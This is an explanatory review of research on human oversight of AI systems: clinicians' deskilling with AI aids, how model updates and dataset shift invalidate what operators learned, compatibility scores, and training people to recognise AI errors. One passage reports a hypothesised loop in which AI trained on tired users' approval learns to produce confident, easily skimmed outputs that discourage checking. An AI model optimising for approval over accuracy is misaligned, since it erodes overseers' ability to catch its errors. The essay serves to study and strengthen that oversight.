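The less experienced doctors in Norway did no worse after using AI than before, but this doesn't show that AI left their skills unharmed. They were still in training, and doctors normally improve over the roughly 17 months that passed on average between the first phase and the last. In an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors, this group's odds of finding a polyp had risen by only 3 percent, well within the range of chance. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so nobody knows whether AI slowed their learning. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

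*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that employers and researchers can generally see how people use the skills they already have, but have much more trouble seeing whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In their August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the stronger claim that overseeing AI wears away the abilities that oversight needs. As agents that carry out many steps on their own do more of the work, they argue, users have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge. Users become less able to judge what the agent does, so they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

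The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired or unskilled users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The loop is a hypothesis, and the paper includes no measurements of it in a working system.

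Most of the paper's evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check its work. For example, the paper cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. This is weak evidence about whether they would notice a false claim in an essay. The paper also cites programmers who complain that supervising agents is stultifying. They may well be right, but boredom is a different problem from lost skill. The Claude Code testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they could not have forgotten how to program that quickly.

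Checking can also be a form of practice. An editor who corrects other people's writing all day doesn't usually forget how to write. The programmers who questioned the AI's code in the Trio experiment did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without AI. So "oversight degrades the overseer" is probably true of someone who approves a stream of requests without working anything out, and much less true of someone who has to find and explain errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would presumably accept some of this, since they recommend that users record their own view before seeing the agent's and regularly work without AI.

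They respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to think oversight is harder with agents, but it isn't evidence that people become worse at it over time.

### The missing measurement

The colonoscopy studies and the Trio experiment measured what people could do without AI, but not whether they had become worse at noticing the AI's errors. A colonoscopy study could measure this by counting the adenomas that the software missed but the doctor found. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest, but participants knew they were taking a test and that there was something to find.

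Unaided skill does not fully replace this measurement. The students in the life-support simulation could all diagnose faults by themselves, yet many followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. People may not use a skill they have when a system has already given them an answer.

Working with AI may also improve one part of checking while weakening another. Over several months, an operator can learn which cases a system tends to get wrong while forgetting how to handle those cases. A test of unaided skill can't show which effect is larger.

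An experiment could test this by randomly assigning operators to work with or without AI for some months, then giving both groups the same AI outputs, some with seeded errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 70 percent, each group would have to judge about 290 errors. That is about 30 operators per group judging ten errors each, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. This would be a large study for a hospital, but smaller than the Norwegian trial.

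### Judging a task one cannot do

The Marvin game showed that people can sometimes judge a system well without being able to do its job. But the workers in that game saw the correct answer after every decision. In a real job, somebody has to supply that answer, and for many tasks only a person who still has the skill can do so.

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, but checks made without the underlying skill catch only certain kinds of error. A manager who can't program can still test whether an invoicing program adds up last month's invoices correctly, but won't notice that the program stores customers' passwords where anyone can read them. Someone who reads no Polish can see that a translated contract is missing one of its dates, but won't notice that a clause now means the opposite.

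An operator who knows when to doubt a system still needs a better answer to replace its output. Suppose a system is right on only half of the unusual cases, and an operator can recognise every such case. If she is right on 90 percent of them, overriding the system gains her 40 correct answers per hundred. If her accuracy has fallen to 60 percent, she gains only ten, and at 50 percent she gains nothing. Marvin's users could get the correct answer by pressing a button, but an operator who has lost the skill has to pass the case to a colleague who still has it, which works only as long as the organisation employs one.

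## How updates and changed conditions make old knowledge wrong

An operator who keeps her own skill can still misjudge an AI system, because what she has learned about it may stop being true. The developer may replace the model with a new version, or the cases the model receives may change.

### A new version

Some programs screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis by giving each image a score of up to 100. The clinic sends everyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested the old and new versions of two such programs on the same 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh.

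Version 7 of CAD4TB, a program for detecting tuberculosis, was clearly better than version 6 at telling people with the disease from people without it, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.82. But the meaning of its scores changed, and the median score among people without tuberculosis fell from 53 to about 10. A doctor who used version 6 could learn that 55 was an ordinary score for someone without tuberculosis, but in version 7 the same score is above the threshold of 50 that catches 90 percent of cases.

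A clinic that installed version 7 and kept its old threshold of 60 would have caught 88 percent of cases instead of 92. In Qin and colleagues' model population of 20,000 adults with 3,800 cases, the change would have meant about 150 more missed patients but about 2,400 fewer laboratory tests. Both versions of the second program, qXR, caught about 93 percent at a threshold of 50, so nobody could have told from the version numbers which program needed a new threshold.

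An update can also change what an unmarked image means. In March 2021, one hospital replaced its chest X-ray software with a version that detected nine kinds of abnormality instead of three, according to *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*. Fluid around the lungs was one of the additions. A doctor used to the new version who moves to a hospital with the old one could easily take an unmarked image to mean there is no fluid.

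### The same model with different cases

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a commercial breast cancer AI program on three years of images from a Scottish screening service. At first the program flagged between 8 and 13 percent of women each month, but on four of the five X-ray machines the figure later jumped to between 24 and 39 percent. The AI had not changed. The jumps came on different dates, and data stored with the images showed that each one coincided with a software upgrade on that machine. The doctors who had read the same images showed no such jump.

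Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 women have cancer and the program flags 7 of those 8 both before and after the upgrade. If it flags 100 women in all before the upgrade and 300 after, the share of flags that are correct falls from about one in 14 to about one in 43. A doctor who had learned how seriously to take a flag would now overestimate the chance of cancer by a factor of three, even though the AI had not changed. No doctor was in this position, because the researchers ran the program on old images.

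Google had a similar problem when it tested its own program at two London screening services (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The researchers had set the program's threshold using images from 2016. In late 2023 it flagged 11 and 12 percent of women at the two services, while the first human readers flagged 4 and 5 percent. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the cause. The program still separated cancers from healthy images as well as before (an AUC of 0.98), so the researchers adjusted the threshold after about two weeks.

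A jump in flags is easy to notice, but a rise in missed cancers would take much longer to show up, because the two services found only 73 cancers in the trial's roughly eight weeks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the program's hit rate from 90 to 80 percent, they would need about 200 cancers from before the change and 200 from after it, or roughly five months of screening for each set.

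Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the cases it later receives. Changes in patients can cause it, as can changes in machines. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But it also notes that even correct alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is overwhelmed, so the nurses' complaints don't show whether the model had become less accurate.

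Operators can also face changed conditions when they move to a new job. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the same sepsis model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. A nurse who moves between these health systems may find the same software noticeably better or worse than she remembers.

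### How a better model can make a worse team

Moving a threshold could correct much of the problem in these medical examples. Operators' beliefs about where a system fails are harder to correct. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested what happens when an update moves the error boundary in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). The main numbers are in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

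Each worker played 150 rounds of the Marvin game. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time for the first 75 rounds, and an update then raised this to 85 percent. For one group, Marvin's errors still followed the same rule after the update. For a second group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For a third group, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

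Workers in the third group earned less after the update than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to learn the new boundary from their losses. Workers whose update only removed errors earned more.

The payments help explain why a five-point improvement did so little for the third group. Workers earned 4 cents for each right answer they accepted, so one who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the last 75 rounds. One false acceptance caused by a mistake about the new boundary loses 16 cents, which cancels the whole gain and takes 80 rounds to earn back. The result therefore applies to the period just after an update. Over several thousand rounds, the more accurate Marvin would probably have earned workers more, provided that nobody updated it again.

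### Counting what an update breaks

To measure this kind of disruption, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose that the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 900, but only 720 of the original 800 remain right:

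| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 720/800, or 90 percent. Accuracy has risen by ten points, but 80 of the new version's 100 errors are on cases where operators had learned to rely on the system.

Suppose an operator had learned the old error boundary perfectly. She accepted the 800 right answers and overrode the 200 wrong ones, which earned her $32 at Marvin's rates. If she does the same after the update, she accepts 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones and earns $16. She gains nothing from the 180 corrected errors, because she still overrides the system on those cases. A newcomer who accepts everything earns $20, so the expert would do better to ignore what she had learned. If she learned the new boundary, she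 could earn $36.

Her knowledge is now useless because the new version is right 90 percent of the time both on the cases she accepts (720 of 800) and on those she overrides (180 of 200). A compatibility score is therefore hard to interpret without the new version's overall accuracy. If the score equals the accuracy, as it does here, what operators learned about the old version no longer helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the score is higher, some of their knowledge still holds, and if it is lower, their knowledge misleads them.

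For this operator, the score is also the chance that an output she accepts is right, so she can compare it with the threshold her stakes require. A score of 90% is enough for the Marvin game, where the threshold is 80%. It is too low for the intensive care example, where the threshold is 99% and her result would drop from a gain of 800 points to a loss of 7,200.

Bansal and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for each old model and 5,000 for its replacement. The replacements performed better in every comparison, but their compatibility scores were low, ranging from 40 to 76 percent. Most commercial updates would probably score higher, because few commercial products are trained on only 200 examples.

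### Update opacity

Operators usually can't see any of this. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. She can't tell whether the software has corrected an old error or made a new one, and she may defer to the new version simply because it is newer.

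People also change their advice, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley responds that a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, and that small changes to a model can have much larger and stranger effects than small changes in what a person knows. The first point needs some qualification, because many systems are now language models, which also give reasons when asked. But a language model has no record of how its predecessor worked, so its answer may be little better than a guess.

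Existing tools for explaining AI outputs don't help much, because they describe only the current version. Hatherley considers three alternatives:

- A bi-factual explanation would compare two real cases and give the reason why the old version said one thing and the new version another. Such explanations would only approximate what changed inside the model, so they could make users confident in a wrong output.
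- An update card would list changes in the model's accuracy, training data, biases and error boundary. Developers would struggle to maintain such cards for a system that changes every other day, and busy users would have one more thing to read.
- Developers could aim for a high compatibility score. This may limit how much an update can improve the model, and it requires known correct answers. Doctors have no agreed test for sepsis, for instance.

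He thinks that until something better exists, hospitals and other high-stakes organizations may often do best with models simple enough for users to follow, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

Hatherley is right that operators are poorly informed about updates, but his article is a philosophical argument, and its evidence that updates harm teams comes from the Marvin game. That game is also a reason to worry less about explanations, because workers learned when Marvin failed without ever knowing why. Most doctors would find an update card with the correct warning "now less reliable for patients over 80" more useful than an account of the model's reasoning that left this out, even though the warning wouldn't explain that reasoning.

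### How often models change

In late 2026, the leading developers of language models release new ones every few weeks or months. Medical software changes more slowly, but still faster than the research on it. The World Health Organization recommended tuberculosis software in March 2021 after reviewing three products. By the time Qin and colleagues published their comparison 15 months later, two of the three had newer versions.

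If a new version arrives every three months, an operator who meets an error only once every 50 working days, as in the earlier example, will see roughly one error from each version. She can learn almost nothing from experience about where that version fails, however good her feedback is.

Many organisations connect over the internet to hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warn that providers update and retire these models on schedules their customers don't control, and sometimes quietly. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, also warn that an update can silently change behaviour that someone has already tested. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

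In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers and measured how far habits the second model picked up on one kind of task carried over to another. This carryover was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o. Liu concludes that only an unannounced update could plausibly explain the change.

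A technical fault seems at least as likely. Liu had reached GPT-4o through a reseller, and the effect returned when he repeated the test through another reseller on 27 June. He also discarded another set of GPT-4o results as faulty because they were all zero. The episode is poor evidence of a silent update, but it shows how hard it is for a customer to tell whether a hosted model has changed.

### Which remedies help

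The simplest remedy is to keep the old version, which preserves what operators know. A hospital that runs the software on its own computers can do this for as long as the developer allows, but it also keeps the old version's errors. At the same hit rate as human radiologists, version 6 of CAD4TB correctly cleared 64 percent of people without tuberculosis and version 7 cleared 76 percent. Keeping the old version also doesn't protect against changes in the cases. The AI in the Scottish study was a fixed version, and it still began to flag three times as many women. Keeping the old version is most useful for gaining time to test the new one.

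Developers can also train the new version to avoid new errors. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, *L*, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues change this to

*L* + *λ* × *D*,

where *D* equals *L* on the cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. With *λ* = 1, breaking something that worked adds twice as much to the penalty as failing to fix an old error. In their tests, developers could raise compatibility some way at little cost in accuracy, but the last part of the improvement was expensive. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, because it copied the old mistakes too.

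To suit a particular operator, an update only has to preserve correct answers on the cases where that operator trusts the system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the training to individual users. On average, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility with the earlier version, but the gain varied widely between users. Personalized training would also give colleagues different versions of the software, so they could no longer warn each other about its errors. A customer who rents a hosted model cannot ensure that the developer uses this or any other method of preserving correct answers.

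Counting the cases whose outcome changed takes less work and should be routine. Average scores can't replace this count. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a breast cancer program on 200 cancers that had appeared between screenings. The old version gave 90 of them its highest risk score, and the new one gave 89 its highest score. The two groups could overlap almost completely or not at all, so the compatibility score for these cancers could be anything from 0 to 99 percent.

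Testers can get the count by running both versions on the same cases. Taib and colleagues did this for another breast cancer program, using 600 cases that Britain's screening programme uses to assess its human readers, according to *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*. The two versions had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94, a difference that could be due to chance. A set of 600 cases can reveal a big change in the error boundary but is too small to reveal a rare one. Even if the new version made no new errors in the test, it could still make one in every 200 cases.

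Testers can do part of this work without knowing the correct answers. If the system answers yes or no, each of the 260 cases in the table that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right is also a changed answer, so an expert could find all 80 new errors by reviewing those 260 and skipping the other 740. Customers can watch a hosted model the same way, by saving its answers to a fixed set of questions and asking them again every week. Some answers will vary by chance, so customers should ask each question several times at the start to see how much variation is normal.

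Release notes that list new failures are useful if operators can recognise something the failures have in common. A doctor who reads that the new version misreads images from the upgraded machines knows which images to check. If the 80 new errors have no visible pattern, the notes can give only their number, which may help her decide how much to check but not which cases.

Operators also need some practice with the new version before they rely on it, since people tend to revise their expectations too slowly. Bansal and colleagues object that frequent updates make retraining impractical, that an update can change too many things to relearn, and that somebody has to prepare the lessons. Drawing the practice cases from those that changed answers part of this objection. In 50 cases drawn at random from the 1,000, an operator would meet about four of the new errors. In 50 drawn from the 260 that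 changed, she would meet about 15, along with about 35 cases on which she no longer needs to override the system. Her trainers would have to tell her that new errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in these practice cases. With a new version every three months, they would also have to repeat the training four times a year, so a hospital may be better off skipping some updates.

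## Training before operators use the system

Before operators start using an AI system, or a new version of one, trainers can warn them that it makes mistakes, let them experience some of its mistakes, teach them from selected examples, or give them rules about where it fails. A general warning takes a minute and fits any system. The other methods require someone to first find out how the particular system fails, so they are worth the trouble only if they work better than a warning.

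### General warnings

The evidence for general warnings is weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle plausible but false answers from AI. In one, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes treated its diagnostic advice much as students who saw no notice did. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

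Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most experiments measure only reliance, so when a warning fails, researchers seldom know whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check it, or checked it and still missed the error.

Even when operators take a general warning seriously, it doesn't show them which outputs are wrong. It can make them override more readily, but it won't raise their d' unless it also makes them look more carefully. Suppose an operator with a d' of 1 reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She overrides 25 of the wrong outputs and about 151 of the correct ones. After a warning, she acts on slighter doubts and overrides 35 wrong outputs and about 293 correct ones. Catching ten more errors justifies rejecting about 142 more correct outputs at the stakes of the intensive care example, but not at those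 of the office example.

### Courses in AI literacy

A longer course can cover how AI systems work and how to evaluate their answers, but it may teach operators little about where a particular system fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to assess the output critically.

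Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 20.

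These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger for doctors who read the flawed advice.

So a 20-hour course does not make doctors immune to an AI system's errors. It may still have helped, since both groups took it and untrained doctors might have done worse. The 14-point difference also doesn't measure automation bias alone, because a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the good advice the other group received on those cases. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown whether flawed advice was worse than none.

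Training in how to write prompts did not prevent overreliance either. Blanchard and colleagues list a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group were given some tasks within the AI's abilities and others beyond them. Trained consultants were still prone to rely on the AI for work it could not do well. This is not very surprising, because learning to write prompts helps users get better answers on tasks the system can do, but doesn't help them recognize which tasks those are.

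A later trial gave doctors information about each recommendation as they worked. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

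The traffic light pointed to particular recommendations, which a course cannot do. But it is an aid rather than training, and the doctors would still have to learn when it is wrong.

### Practising with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) provides the clearest comparison between warning people about failures and letting them experience failures. It analysed results from 23 engineering students who used a version of the life-support simulator. The students first spent a session finding and repairing faults by hand, then practised for an hour with an automated aid that raised an alarm for each fault and diagnosed it.

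The experimenters told every student that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout the practice hour. For the rest, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenters gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so they knew the aid had missed some.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

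| | Warned only | Warned and trained on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed to notice the first missed fault** | 80% | 18.2% |
| **Failed to notice the second missed fault** | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Judging by the percentages, eight of the ten warned students overlooked the first fault the aid missed, compared with two of the eleven trained students. Even in groups this small, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained students had also kept a closer watch when the aid reported nothing wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute while the warned students opened about 14.

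By the second missed fault, the gap had almost disappeared, because the warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. The training let students learn this lesson when a missed fault did no harm. This matters most for systems that rarely fail, because the first fault they miss on the job may be the one that does harm.

### Each kind of failure needs its own practice

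Training on missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Seventeen of the 23 students (74 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost equal shares in the two groups. On average, both groups had opened only 60 percent of the readings needed to verify the earlier diagnoses. Students who caught the error had opened 89 percent of those readings, compared with 49 percent for students who missed it. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong.

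A companion study did the reverse. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training and only warned the others. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the system any more often when the aid reported no fault. So in both studies, practice with one kind of failure improved checking only for that kind.

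These results seem to contradict the finding that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. One possible reason is that the aid's two functions were easy to tell apart. Students had to watch the gauges while nothing seemed to be happening in case the aid missed a fault, and open particular readings after an alarm in case its diagnosis was wrong. Students who trained on missed alarms had also seen the aid diagnose the other eight faults correctly, so they had good evidence that it was better at diagnosing faults than at detecting them. Chatbot users see the same text box whether they ask about history or arithmetic, and may have no such evidence.

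After missing two faults, the students may also have picked up a habit of glancing at the gauges without forming any opinion about the aid's diagnoses. The experiment was too small to rule out some carryover. With about a dozen students in each group, the true difference between the groups in the share who followed the wrong diagnosis could be as large as 35 percentage points in either direction.

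Trainers would be unwise to assume that practice with one kind of failure prepares operators for others. If a program both marks suspicious spots on a scan and estimates whether each is cancer, radiologists should practise with spots it fails to mark and with spots it misjudges. Training for each kind of failure is much harder with a general-purpose language model. It can invent a source, leave out a clause from a summary, misread a table or add up a column wrongly, and each of these errors requires a different check. No course can include them all, so it makes sense to start with failures that do serious harm and are hard to notice.

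Driver training raises the same question of how far practice with one failure prepares people for another. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposes that drivers experience the limits of their car's assistance system in a simulator before they do so on the road. As an earlier example of what goes wrong without training, he cites drivers unfamiliar with antilock brakes who were surprised by how the brakes behaved and reacted in ways that stopped them from working properly.

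In his plan, one group would practise only routine driving, while another would also face ice, fog, obstacles, false alarms and hazards that the system misses. A month later, both groups would drive through situations from the training and through new ones. This would measure how much they had forgotten and how well they could still apply the training to new situations, which a test on the day of training cannot show. The paper proposes this study but reports no results, so it is not evidence that the training works.

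### Choosing examples to teach from

Letting a system fail at random during practice wastes time if operators would catch most of the failures anyway. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a method for choosing the examples people will learn most from.

The method begins with a simple theory of how people learn. A person starts with a habit, such as using the AI only when unsure. After a lesson, the person remembers an example and what the right choice was, and makes the same choice on cases that seem similar enough. On all other cases, the old habit applies. The trainer's computer can simulate such a learner and choose examples as follows:

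1. For each case in a large set with known answers, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This gives the right choice for that case.
2. Take each case as a possible example and draw regions of different sizes around it, containing the cases most similar to it. In the strictest version, every case in a region must have the same right choice.
3. For each example and region, simulate how many errors the learner would make on the whole set after that lesson.
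4. Keep the example that prevents the most errors, then repeat the search for the next one, taking into account what the learner already knows.

Suppose somebody answers 100 questions and never uses the AI. On 30 questions about musicians, she gets 15 right and the AI gets all 30. On 20 about films, she gets 15 right and the AI gets all 20. On 50 about football, the AI is always wrong. The method first teaches her to use the AI for musicians, which gains 15 correct answers, and then for films, which gains five. It skips football because she already ignores the AI there. A trainer who looked only for the AI's errors would have started with football, which would not have changed her answers.

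Choosing one example at a time may not give the best possible set, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be. If *L*₀ is the learner's number of errors without teaching and *L*\* the number with the best set of a given size, then the chosen set leaves at most

(1 − 1/*e*) × *L*\* + (1/*e*) × *L*₀

errors, where *e* is about 2.718. In other words, the method achieves at least 63 percent of the possible improvement. If an untaught person makes 100 errors and the best nine examples would cut this to 40, the chosen nine leave no more than about 62. The proof applies to the strictest version and to people who learn exactly as the theory assumes.

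Simulations suggest that the trainer needs to know a lot about the trainee. In one set, untaught learners were 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. Thirty well-chosen examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points. When the program choosing the examples had no information about the learner's strengths and habits, and the learner generalised imprecisely, the gap was still 15.1 points, so the teaching had barely helped.

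### What people learned from nine examples

Mozannar and colleagues then taught real people, recruited online. Participants could answer questions from short Wikipedia passages themselves or leave them to a simulated AI. The questions covered 11 topics, and on each topic the AI was either always right or always wrong.

Each of the nine lessons had four stages. The participant first tried a question, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether using the AI would have been better. Next, the participant saw words typical of the region and two examples from its edge, one just inside it and one just outside, where the right choice was the opposite. Finally, the participant wrote down a rule. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* gives the example "This AI is not good at predicting flowers."

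The test had 15 questions, of which the AI could answer seven correctly. Participants who had taken the lessons had to decide whether to use the AI's answer before seeing it, so they had to rely on what they had learned. A second group learned from examples chosen by an older method, without the contrasting pairs. A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answers before deciding. Each group had 50 people. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

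| | Full lessons | Older method | No lessons, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| **Questions they answered themselves** | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| **Questions they left to the AI** | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

People with the full lessons did about as well as people who could see the AI's answers. Their advantage came from the questions they answered themselves. They scored 50.7 on the questions they left to the AI, compared with about 46.7 if they had left questions to it at random. They had apparently become better at recognising which questions they could answer, but hardly any better at recognising which ones the AI could.

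Of the 50 people who had the full lessons, 25 wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 of the 50 who learned by the older method. Those who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. The World Economic Forum's article presents these figures as percentages of questions answered correctly. Some of the gap may be because people who are good at working out rules are also good at answering questions.

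Even people with accurate rules scored only 53.4 on what they left to the AI. The AI was perfect on its good topics, so they could have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied by following their own rules. The screen displayed the rules during the test, so they can't simply have forgotten them. Mozannar told the World Economic Forum that people did not always follow their own rules, and that the researchers did not know why.

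### Deriving rules in plain language

Half of the participants failed to work out the right rules, so an obvious next step was to tell people the rules. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, people who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail were better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. But those experiments used invented AI systems and invented descriptions, and for a real system someone has to discover the rules first.

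Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the discovery. They first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI without any lessons. A program then converted each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar cases close together. It searched for regions where people would do better if they changed their habit. The gain from a rule is

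*G* = Σ (*loss from the old habit* − *loss from following the rule*),

summed over the cases in the region. If people get 30 of 100 images wrong in a region when they follow their old habit, and would get 12 wrong by using the AI, the rule "use the AI here" gains 18. The search also requires each region to be neither tiny nor huge, and can require most of its cases to call for the same choice.

A region is only a set of numbers, so a language model describes it in words, using 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside. The program then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new description. For a region of pictures of empty highways at night, the first description was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather", which left out the absence of cars.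 After the program found a busy city street as a counterexample, and after another round, the description mentioned an "uncongested highway".

In the lessons, people tried an example from each region and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the rule, how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and a gallery of other cases from it. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

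### When rules helped and when they didn't

Mozannar and colleagues tested the rules on a task in which people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Each condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 images. Everyone who worked with the AI had read a summary of its overall accuracy and its accuracy on several types of image.

| | Accuracy | Share of images on which people pressed "Use AI" |
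|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Lessons with rules | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Lessons with examples and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| Rules on screen during the task, no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% |
| Lessons and rules on screen | 79.9% | 66.5% |

The lessons with rules raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over no lessons, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. No other condition improved accuracy significantly. But the lessons with rules beat the lessons without them by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the lessons without rules also used regions from a different program. The experiment therefore shows that the lessons with rules helped as a whole, but it doesn't show whether stating the rules contributed.

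Displaying the rules during the task as well made people press the button far more often without making them more accurate. They may have stopped judging the images and followed the screen's recommendations instead.

In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those without lessons got 75.0 percent right and those with lessons got 74.4 percent, so the lessons had no measurable effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was less to gain from lessons here because the AI was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone and its explanations sometimes indicated uncertainty.

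### Why teaching rules had failed

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) considered three other possible reasons: there were no patterns worth teaching, the program found the wrong ones, or the experiment measured the wrong thing.

Two numbers help determine whether a pattern in a model's errors is worth teaching to operators. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers under the pattern divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors and gets 25 of 60 fraction problems wrong, the pattern "fractions" has a coverage of 25 percent and an error ratio of 25/35, or about 0.71. A vague pattern such as "difficult problems" might have high coverage, but it would also include many correct answers, which would lower its error ratio.

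Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means that the model is wrong at least one time in three. By this standard, GPT-3.5 had teachable error patterns on the exam questions. It met the minimum in all five mathematical subjects and in two health subjects. Those two health subjects together accounted for 37 percent of its errors on health.

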